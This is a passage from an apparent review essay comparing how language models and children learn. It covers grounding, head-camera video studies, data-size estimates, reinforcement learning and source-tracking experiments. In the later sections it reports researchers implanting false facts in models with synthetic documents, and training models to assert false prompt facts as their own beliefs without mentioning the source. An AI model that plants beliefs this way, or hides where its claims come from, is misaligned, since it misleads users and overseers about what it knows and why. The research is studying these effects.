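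Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks that experiments should settle more of the argument. Critics often fail to separate a text-only model's lack of contact with the world from its lack of a wish to communicate. Pavlick points out that symbols can have meaning without communication, as when someone invents a private notation to solve a problem. Some philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought and its relations to other words. We understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", for example, though nobody has met the child. If these philosophers are right, whether a model's words have meaning depends mainly on whether its concepts are related to one another as people's are.

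A model that has the right relations between colour words should need only a few examples to match them to real colours, just as a lost person who learns which way is north and which way is east can work out the other directions. Pavlick and a colleague tested this by giving large language models examples of primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then name distant colours such as navy well above chance, though far from perfectly. In another experiment, her group trained a simple conversion from an image-processing network's output to the input of a text-only language model, which then produced recognisable captions. When the image network had learned without any words, the captions were only roughly right, and one called a tennis racket a baseball bat.

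These results support the view that text teaches a model much of the structure of the visible world, but they also show that text alone does not connect that structure to the world itself. A lost walker who knows that south is the opposite of north still needs someone to show her which way north is. The model needed its examples for the same reason, although it needed few of them. A blind person could not use such examples, since no one can show her a colour. In this one respect, a text-only model that later receives images is better placed than she is.

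To find out whether grounding makes a difference, Pavlick says, researchers should compare two models that have learned from the same language, one with access to the world and one without. Her group tried this with cooking videos and found no difference, but she does not rely on the result because the group may have combined the words and pictures badly. Xu and colleagues' comparison does not meet her standard either, so her main claim, that the question is open and empirical, still stands. But that claim gives defenders of the analogy only limited support, because Pavlick proposes language models as possible models of adult understanding and says that children do not learn by reading the internet and predicting each word.

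She also replies to critics who think words must refer to real things. Most people use many names for things they have never encountered. Readers of her article can refer to her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, because they learned the name from someone who knew her. A model that has read the article seems to be part of the same chain, but so does a photocopier that has copied it. Nobody thinks a photocopier refers to anyone's grandmother, so something about how the model uses the name has to make the difference.

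In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things people mean by grounding, including a link to the senses and a link to what words refer to, and argue that the link to what words refer to is the important one here. Like Millikan, they think a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Pretraining mostly selects settings that predict text. Further training on people's ratings can select settings because they help a model give answers that are true of the world, and this could give its internal states the function of carrying information about the world. On this account, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

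One weakness is that raters reward answers that seem true to them. A model could earn that reward by learning what people believe about tomatoes, and its states would then have the function of tracking those beliefs rather than facts about tomatoes. Because people's beliefs about tomatoes are often true, it is hard to tell which function training has produced.

Sensory ratings cannot show whether Mollo and Millière are right, because people can refer to things they know little about. Hilary Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms. A text-only model might refer to spoons in the same way and still misjudge how much the hand is involved in using them. That would answer critics who say its words are about nothing. It would not establish premise 4, because Putnam could have learned to tell the trees apart on a walk with a forester,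 which knowing the word had not taught him to do.

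## Neural networks trained on first-hand data

A text-only model has no first-hand experience, so studying one cannot show what difference such experience makes to a network. Researchers have therefore trained other networks on data closer to a person's own experience. Some use video from cameras worn on young children's heads, and others let a network act and then correct it according to the results. If premise 4 is true and mediated content can do whatever first-hand experience does, training on this kind of data should make little difference to what a network can learn.

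### Learning words from one child's video

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They had 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

One part of their network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they did not. For frame $i$ in a group of $N$ pairs, the loss is

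$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of frame $i$ to utterance $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. A second term does the same for each utterance.

Suppose a frame shows a ball while an adult says "throw the ball", and the only other utterance in the group is "mind the stairs". If the frame's similarities to the two utterances are 0.3 and 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.07, a common value, the network gives the right utterance a probability of about 0.95, and the loss is 0.06. If both similarities were 0.2, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The timing of the speech supplies the target, as the next word does in language modelling.

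To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and had it pick the matching frame from four. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 common words, where guessing would give 25%. When they shuffled the training pairs, so that speech no longer matched what the child saw, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%.

The gap was much larger for pictures unlike the child's surroundings. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the child-trained network scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The child-trained network also associated the word "hand" with sand, a mistake that a child with hands of its own would be very unlikely to make for long. The network made this mistake because adults mainly mentioned hands while the child was playing in sand.

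### Larger collections of children's video

The child in that study was one of three whose families had made such recordings. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) trained separate networks on each child's video and tested them on 41 words. The best scores were 51%, 49% and 43%. In the recordings behind the lowest score, the parents often talked to each other about things the child could not see. Training on about 3.5 times as much data from the first child helped surprisingly little, with a score of 63.2% on the original 22 words. CLIP scored 66.7%, however, which suggests that some of those test frames were ambiguous for any network.

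A newer collection, BabyView, is much larger. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of it from 48 children. To separate learning to see from learning words, they took vision networks that were already trained and taught only the link between images and words. With a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the system scored 81.6% on 60 kinds of object. With vision networks trained only on BabyView, it did far worse, though still better than chance. The internet-trained networks also did better when the test pictures came from children's own videos, so their advantage was not merely due to the test photographs looking like internet photographs.

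These results are the opposite of what should happen if video from a child's point of view were especially good training data. But the comparison is not a fair test, because the amounts of data differed so much. At one frame per second, the whole BabyView collection comes to fewer than 10 million frames, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, compared more similar amounts of data. Their network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The complete frame already shows what things look like, so the partial frame mainly adds information about how those things have moved. Once the network is trained, the researchers can find an object by shifting a small patch of it in a picture. Whatever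 the network predicts will move with the patch belongs to the same object.

Trained on 868 hours of BabyView, this network correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It also found objects nearly as well as systems trained on human labels. Training the same design on about 670 hours of much more varied internet video made a modest difference, and 132 hours from a single child were nearly as good for most tasks. But V-JEPA 2, a video network of a different design, did noticeably worse at predicting how objects would move when trained only on children's video. How much a network learns from this kind of data therefore depends heavily on its design. Aw and colleagues also wrote the procedures for finding objects and judging depth themselves, and they suggest that evolution might have supplied children with something similar.

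### How far these networks learn like children

Most head-camera networks go through the same recordings many times in random order, which no child can do. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusions about how children learn. The 2026 paper's network learned words from a single chronological pass through a child's video. One version of Aw and colleagues' network also went through one child's recordings once, in order of age, and did about as well as the original. Repetition and random order therefore do not seem essential, which answers part of Bowers's objection.

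Children and models also differ in how their word knowledge grows, and this difference is harder to remove. Frank and colleagues compared their models' progress with parents' reports of which words children know. By their first birthday, children have been awake for more hours than the models had in training, yet they recognise few of the test words. Their knowledge then grows very quickly during the second year. The models start to learn from small amounts of data and improve much more gradually. Better memory, attention and social understanding might explain the children's acceleration, and the models do not develop in any equivalent way. So even with data from children's own surroundings, these results count against premise 5, that a network changes in response to its data much as a person does.

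Children may also be better at picking out the useful moments. An automatic check found that only about 10% of the utterances in Frank and colleagues' data referred to something visible in the frame, although comparison with human judgements suggested the true figure was nearer 16%. When the researchers trained their best model on that 10% alone, its score rose from 81.6% to 88.8%. The model depended on another AI system to sort the utterances, whereas a toddler can follow a speaker's gaze, or point at a dog and wait to hear its name.

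### Whether the video is first-hand for the network

Head-camera video is mediated content for a network, because only the child was there with the ball. But it lacks some of the usual weaknesses of mediated content, since nobody described the ball in words or chose a flattering angle, and the video includes the dull minutes that a photographer would have left out.

The child, however, chose where to look, and those choices shaped the network's training data. When a toddler lifts a cup to her face, it fills the frame, and a parent may well name it at that moment. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network learns passively and that the child's actions and attention probably contributed to its success.

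In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much making such choices matters. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for about three hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. Bars connected to the harness carried the other kitten through the same movements in a small gondola, where its feet could not reach the floor. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first changed its view by walking.

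After an average of about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also avoided a glass sheet over a steep drop. The carried kittens did neither, but they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to connect their own movements with changes in what they see before they can guide their behaviour by sight.

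A network trained on a toddler's video is much like the kitten in the gondola, since another creature's movements produce everything it sees. Aw and colleagues' network still learned to judge distance, but the two results are compatible because the tests were different. The network only had to indicate which point was farther away, whereas the kittens had to use distance to control their legs. The carried kittens may have seen the drop without having learned how to respond to it.

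The gondola kittens may also have failed to learn because they were bored and not paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that could not walk around learned to avoid a drop if they had moving toy cars to watch. If that is right, passive experience can teach more than Held and Hein thought.

Acting also lets a learner check a guess, an advantage that the kittens' test did not measure. A child who is unsure whether a cup is full can lift it, but a network trained on the child's video learns the answer only if the child happened to do so. Aw and colleagues describe the patches they move in a picture as stand-ins for actions. Moving a patch shows what the network predicts would happen if someone pushed the cup, but only a real push can show that the prediction is wrong.

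### How much data children and networks get

Critics of the comparison often point out that language models read vastly more than any child hears. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that children actually get at least as much data, because they can see. His estimate starts from the roughly 16,000 hours that a child has been awake by the age of four. Each hour has 3,600 seconds, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the total is

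$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens of text in 2024. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or about half as much as the child has seen. In an earlier version of the estimate, LeCun assumed ten bytes per second for each fibre, which would mean the child has seen 19 times as much data as the models.

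Measured in words, however, Llama 3's training data is far larger than a child's. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that children hear about 42 million words between the ages of one and five, based on eight hours a day at 3,600 words an hour. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is roughly 270,000 times as many as a child hears. Vong and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which over the same four years would make the ratio between 400,000 and 1.4 million.

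The rates in Frank and colleagues' paper, 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour, allow two more comparisons over four years.

| What one counts | Child | Network | Which gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 42 million | 11 trillion (Llama 3) | Network, by 270,000 times |
| Utterances or captions that go with a view | 11 million | 400 million (CLIP) | Network, by 36 times |
| Images, at one per second for the child | 58 million | 1.7 billion (Frank and colleagues' vision network) | Network, by 30 times |
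| Bytes | 115 trillion, from the eyes | 60 trillion, from text (Llama 3) | Child, by about 2 times |

Bytes are probably the least informative of these units. By this method, a child receives as many bytes from an hour of staring at a wall as from an hour at a zoo. Children blind from birth get none of LeCun's visual bytes and still learn to talk, so learning language can't depend on those bytes. His figure better supports the narrower claim that a child has far more material than a text-only model for learning how objects look and move.

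Networks are often trained on far more words than a child hears, but this does not show that they need trillions of words for everything. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. At the rate behind the 42 million figure, a child would hear 10 million words in about one year and 100 million in about ten. The organisers reported that the winners of the first round did better on the contest's tests, many of which concern grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words.

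The 2024 round let entrants add images, and none of those who did beat the organisers' baseline models. Images may still be useful, but nobody had found a way to benefit from them at that scale. Entries that used more computation tended to do better, partly because they could go over the same text many times. The 2025 rules limited entries to ten passes.

Lake told Scientific American that today's models do not need as much input as they get to generalise. The evidence supports him for grammar and common nouns. It doesn't extend to the broad factual knowledge that people use chatbots for, since neither a model nor a child can learn the population of Lisbon from 100 million words that never mention it.

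### Silver and Sutton's case for learning from action

Critics like Sutton think a learner must act, so child-sized data would not satisfy them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but cannot take it far beyond what people already know, because new theorems and scientific discoveries are not in the data yet. They also point out that a model trained to reproduce human thought inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world.

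They propose four changes:

- A system should learn from one continuing stream of experience over months or years, not from short conversations that leave no trace.
- It should act through instruments, software and machines as well as through conversation.
- Its rewards should come from what happens in the world, not from an expert's opinion of its answer.
- It should plan by predicting the effects of its own actions, and need not reason in human language.

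Their cake example illustrates the point about rewards. If an expert scores a recipe just by reading it, the system can never discover a good cake that the expert would have underrated. The score depends on how the cake tastes only if somebody bakes it, eats it and reports whether it was delicious.

This distinction differs from the one between first-hand experience and mediated content. The system learns about the cake only from what a person says, and the reward is useful because the person speaks after eating. Silver and Sutton accept that experience can include human data, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience involves people. They object only to testimony that nobody has checked against the result.

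Learning from experience is also slow and sometimes dangerous. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that cannot finish overnight, though they present this delay as a possible safeguard. The delay and the danger are equally reasons to learn from records when they exist. For example, a book would be a better guide to mushrooms than a system that had to discover every poisonous one for itself.

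### What reinforcement learning has delivered

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It then produced about 100 million more while a program checked whether they were valid, and it reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The gold-medal models that Patel mentioned to Sutton followed in 2025 and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In programming, running the code provides a similar check. Frank and colleagues used Claude Code, a system that writes and runs programs, to help analyse their data and train their models.

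It is less clear how much of this ability reinforcement learning creates. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems at the first attempt, but when both had hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 independent attempts with a probability of

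$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but training may only have made it more likely to give a solution it could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia reported in the same year that longer training let a model solve some problems that the original model never solved. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different amounts and kinds of training.

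Neural networks can learn from their own experience without starting from human examples. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. But board games have exact rules and a definite winner, and the method needs some substitute for these in medicine or history. Silver and Sutton also describe systems that learn from a continuing stream of experience. Developers have made less progress towards this, since a model's parameters still normally stay fixed while people use it.

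These results are mixed for the defender's argument. They count against premise 4, because checking its own attempts improves a model in ways that training on more text had not. But most of these successes started from human records, such as the 100,000 proofs used to train AlphaProof. A student who reads worked examples and then does exercises learns in a similar way.

### Language models as cultural technologies

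Another group of critics thinks it is a mistake to compare language models with learners at all. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group the models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use what other people have found out. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know without knowing anything itself. In the same way, they argue, someone who gets a chatbot's help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

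On this view, comparing a model to a human learner is a mistake, because the model is more like a book about Antarctica than like the person who learns from reading it. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them to fit the evidence and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies pass on the results, and without such discoveries there would be nothing worth passing on. *AI as Social Technology*, in which Farrell and Shalizi restate the view, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

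The description of these systems as a technology for transmitting culture seems right about how people use them, but something can transmit culture and also learn, as a schoolteacher does. The contents of a library's books do not change how its catalogue handles new queries, whereas training changes a network in ways that let it solve new problems. That change is learning in at least the sense that psychologists apply to rats.

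Farrell and colleagues' better argument is that imitation and discovery are different abilities. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this by asking children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which people associate with a compass, and a teapot, which looks nothing like one but has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less reliably. A newer model might pass only because the experiment has since appeared in its training data, so a fairer test would use unpublished problems.

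AlphaProof's proofs are a partial reply, because it found and checked solutions that were not in its data. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the abilities they list, and they mention robots as early attempts, but they deny that making language models larger will produce those abilities. Silver and Sutton largely agree, since they also think that a system trained only on human records will repeat what people already believe, but they are much more optimistic about how soon reinforcement learning can change this.

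## Experiments on whether language models track where information came from

A model that learns from human records repeats what people have written, so it matters which people it repeats. A careful reader gives an encyclopaedia more weight than a joke, or at least remembers later that a claim came from a joke. A model might do something similar in three ways, which are easy to confuse. It might recognise what kind of source a text comes from while reading it, learn more from some sources than from others, or be able to say afterwards where it learned a particular fact. On the record reading, people lack only the last of these abilities, and fewer experiments have tested models for it than for the other two.

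### Cues in unlabelled text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers usually discard each document's author, date and web address before pretraining, so the model gets text from all the sources mixed together. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*: pages about Tim Cook of Apple include both biographies and a meme saying that he doesn't cook anymore. The model has only the text itself to distinguish them.

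In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) argue that a model must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Training also seldom presents two documents on the same subject together, which makes disagreements between them harder to detect.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, gave their models the first 100 tokens of Guardian articles by 13 authors. A small classifier that read the models' later layers identified the author every time. This shows that a model can represent who wrote the text it is processing, or at least something that goes with the author, such as a favourite subject, but not that it will still connect a fact with its author when the text is no longer in its input.

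### Training with web addresses

Gao and colleagues put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The address did not count towards the loss, so the model could use it to predict the text but was not trained to predict the address itself. For the last tenth of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Without this step, the model did much worse on tests that lacked addresses.

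A model with 1.6 billion parameters that trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The labels therefore reduced the data needed by a third, but the difference in scores was only one percentage point, and the researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once.

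The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia website came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com worked too. The model had evidently learned what kind of text to expect from each kind of site and answered accordingly. This is general knowledge about sources, like knowing that tabloids exaggerate without remembering which stories one read in a tabloid.

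Gao and colleagues tested whether the addresses helped because the model learned to rely on good websites. They replaced each address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the average score was again 56.7%. Marking which pages came from the same site was therefore enough, even when the label did not identify that site as, for example, Wikipedia. Short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" did almost as well, at 56.6%, so grouping pages by topic instead of source also worked. The model may have learned which groups were most useful and learned more from them, or the groups may have helped it organise the training text. Gao and colleagues suggest both explanations but do not decide between them.

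Fan and colleagues reduced the training data needed by more when they used full web addresses, which include the page as well as the site. After 60 billion tokens, their model performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. But the advantage appeared only when the test put five worked examples before each question. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Labels for quality and topic brought no clear benefit, and neither did Gao and colleagues' recipe when Fan and colleagues tried it. They suggest that differences in data, models and tests may explain why their result differed from Gao and colleagues'.

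In *Beyond URLs*, the later paper, it turned out that the quality and topic labels had been too coarse. The quality label had only three levels. With finer scores for how educational a page was, the model again needed 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and with finer topic labels it needed 80 billion. The researchers also tried putting the label after the text and training the model to predict it. These are the average scores on nine tests, with ordinary training at 46.7%:

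| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, finer score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Putting the label after the text tests the record reading more directly, because the model then has to name the source itself. Putting addresses there hardly changed the scores, but the tests measured general knowledge, and a model could get better at naming sources without knowing more about anything else. Predicting an address right after reading the page also tests whether the model recognises the source rather than whether it remembers it.

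Fan and colleagues point out that the end of a web address often summarizes the page. Part of the apparent benefit of knowing the source may therefore come from knowing the subject in advance.

### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

A label could also affect how far a model treats a statement in its training data as true when it answers questions. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by inventing aliases for famous people. A training sentence might consist of a tag, the alias "xyz" and the name "Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. The tags were random strings of letters, so the model initially had no basis for treating them differently.

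Statements with one tag always identified an alias correctly, and other training texts confirmed them through questions and answers, such as one that asked what xyz did and gave the answer "Queen". Statements with a second tag were always wrong, so if one said that abc was Socrates, the answers to questions about abc did not fit Socrates. The model saw about 1,000 aliases with each tag. The researchers then trained it on statements about new aliases, with the same tags but no questions that could confirm or refute them.

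Afterwards, the model was more likely to answer as if a new statement were true when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 repetitions. During training, the model had predicted both kinds of statement about equally well, so it had learned to predict the unreliable statements but used them less when answering.

In the earlier example of the shop with fresh bread, the speaker's record changed only what the learner predicted, but here the tag's record changed how much the model learned from new statements. The model behaved as if it had a higher learning rate for one source than for the other, although nobody had designed the training procedure to treat sources differently.

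The effect was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which they could not explain. On that question, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable tag but not to give the reliable one extra weight.

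Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got a rather different result when they trained false facts into models. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated this as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and as many ordinary web pages. The model used the false fact in tasks such as writing software for a smart oven. It usually kept to facts of this kind even after the researchers told it that its fine-tuning had included something false.

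The researchers then changed how credible the documents looked. One version mentioned only real, well-known people and institutions, another mentioned invented but believable ones, and a third mentioned none. These changes did not affect how far the model accepted the false facts. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the model's belief on some tests, possibly because those tests used technical language.

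It did matter that the documents stated the fact clearly and did not contradict one another. Models could learn the fact even from documents with unfilled placeholders for names if the documents met these conditions. The number of documents also mattered. Models usually came to believe the fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 of them, and for the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set many times worked about as well as using a larger set.

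The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different kinds of sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a source that had always been right with one that had always been wrong. Slocum and colleagues compared famous experts with unknown experts and with no experts, and none of these had a record of being wrong. A textbook can seem reliable without naming any authorities. To repeat the first experiment with realistic documents, researchers would have to attribute the cake temperature to a source whose claims the model had repeatedly seen refuted.

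The tags also indicated a statement's reliability much better than names do in ordinary text. In the first experiment, a tag perfectly predicted whether a statement would agree with the answers, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they made the tags less reliable. Many hoaxes on the web cite Harvard professors, so a model may gain little from using such names to judge a statement.

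Repetition may also have hidden a difference. In the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example, a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 reached 0.488 after three reports. A rate of 0.1 would give only 0.271, but after 40 reports both learners would be above 0.98. If the model learned twice as fast from credible documents, the difference might have disappeared long before the 40,000th document. Training on a few hundred documents and changing only their apparent source could test this.

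If repetition can make up for a poor source, models can learn false claims during ordinary pretraining because people like to repeat them. Similarly, people pick up errors even from stories they know are fiction.

### Unreliable sources in the context

A model that searches the web has the documents and their addresses in its context while it answers. It doesn't need to have stored anything about their origin, so this should be the easiest case for tracking sources.

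Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a person's nationality. They measured how attributing the tables to different sources shifted the models' answers. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The sources were invented too, so the models were responding to the type of source and not to the reputation of a particular newspaper.

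Repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the models' preferences for more credible sources, although copies of a claim add no independent evidence. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce this repetition bias by up to 79%, while the models kept most of their original preferences.

The SMeL test looks at whether models act on such preferences when they have to answer questions or write summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, with matching web addresses. In one task, the only document with an answer was unreliable, and the model was supposed to say that it did not know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything that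 only the unreliable document said. The instructions always told it to disregard untrustworthy sources. With fan fiction as the unreliable source and, where there was a second document, Britannica as the reliable one, the models failed this often:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose Britannica's figure over the story's | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
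| Keep the story out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

When Britannica and a fan fiction story disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica's answer, so it could evidently tell them apart. But when it had only the story, it almost always took the answer from there. All the models also correctly identified the better sources when the researchers asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

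The younger children who kept using a website after hearing that it contained errors may have had the same difficulty holding back an answer. The evidence for this difficulty is stronger for the models, because some of their outputs expressed doubt before giving an answer.

The first task is rather strict because it required the model to abstain. An answer that gave the figure with a warning about its source would presumably have counted as a failure, though many users would find it helpful. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering generally did better, so newer ones may well score higher.

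Training can also make models less likely to mention their sources. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to make models present false facts from the prompt as their own beliefs. They then prompted the models with false facts from other collections, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Models from three families asserted between 74% and 100% of these without referring to the prompt. So a model's failure to mention a source is only weak evidence that it has no access to the source.

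### Telling its own words from the user's

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined, and is one kind of source monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a word-pair task for six models from the Gemma and Llama families. Sometimes the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second, and sometimes it received only the first and had to generate a second. It then had to identify whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

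When the question came straight after each pair, all six models identified their own words every time. This result is less impressive because the word was still in the context and some models claimed words as their own too readily. In one version of the test, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified only 47.9% of the supplied words, so it claimed more than half of them as its own. Models also sometimes miscopied a supplied word, which made the question about its source hard to answer correctly.

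In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. The pattern reversed. On average, they were right about 66.4% of the supplied words and 47.6% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. In half of the conversations, the models learned after each answer whether it was correct. The averages hide a large difference between these conversations and the rest:

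| | Supplied words | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, most of the models could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones and tended to answer "supplied". A model that is right about 38.5% of its own words attributes the other 61.5% to the user. It also attributes 76.3% of the supplied words to the user, so its answers depend only slightly on where the word came from. As with Anna and her neighbour's stories, one has to look at both figures together. They do not show that models have a good memory for supplied words and a poor one for their own. One Gemma model was wrong about every one of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

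Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. Without feedback and with the shorter list, it separated the two kinds about as well as an unbiased judge who is right 84% of the time. Feedback improved its answers further but made its confidence a misleading guide to whether they were right. Feedback also made the smallest Gemma model systematically give the wrong answer.

People doing closely related tasks score well above chance but not perfectly, and their answers are biased in the same direction as the models'. On average, the models did better than people when tested immediately and worse after a delay. Ranjan and colleagues treat the comparison as only qualitative because the human experiments differed in design and length. They interpret the reversal using the source monitoring framework, which holds that perceived items leave richer detail in memory. For most of the models, the strong tendency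 to answer "supplied" is a simpler explanation.

After the delay, a person has only her memory to go on, but the models' earlier words were still in the conversation, which normally marks who wrote what. A model that gets the source wrong is therefore more like someone who misreads her own notes. However, the researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default. If some conversations exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the model would have had to guess. Llama 3.3's good results make it less likely that this explains everything.

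### Traces of training in the parameters

The text in that experiment didn't change the models' parameters, so the results don't show whether a model retains information about where it learned that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can test this only by controlling what a model learns in training and looking for traces of the source afterwards.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for traces of when a model had learned something. They divided 16,000 famous people into six groups, replaced their names with aliases, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on one group after another. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity as it read questions about the aliases. On aliases left out of its training, the probe could tell the first group from the last about 90% of the time. After further fine-tuning, the model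 itself could report an alias's training stage with about 80% accuracy.

This trace is more like the clues in the source monitoring framework than like a label. It depended on how recently and how much the model had trained on the material. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group began to look like the newest. Similarly, a person who finds a fact fresh in her mind may infer that she learned it recently, and may be wrong if someone has just reminded her of it.

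Slocum and colleagues used probes to try to distinguish true facts from the false ones they had trained into models. The probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers had also trained in some true facts by the same method, to make sure that the probes were not just detecting synthetic documents. When they left these true facts out, the probes detected more of the false ones, which suggests that the training method had left its own trace. But a model does not necessarily use a trace that a probe can find, and the model trained on the false baking temperature kept recommending it.

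Developers can also train a model to name its sources. Fan and colleagues describe work by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, who added document identifiers in a short phase after pretraining so that a model could cite the documents it had learned from. Ordinary models get no such training, but when asked where they learned a fact, they can still name a likely source, much as people infer that they must have heard something at school.

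The order of training would not help an ordinary model much in tracking where its information came from. It might help the model distinguish facts learned in fine-tuning from those learned earlier, but developers mix most sources together in pretraining. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed their six groups of data from the start, the probes did no better than guessing. When they trained on the groups in order and then mixed them for 30 more passes, the probes could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time.

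## How courts and officials have used the comparison

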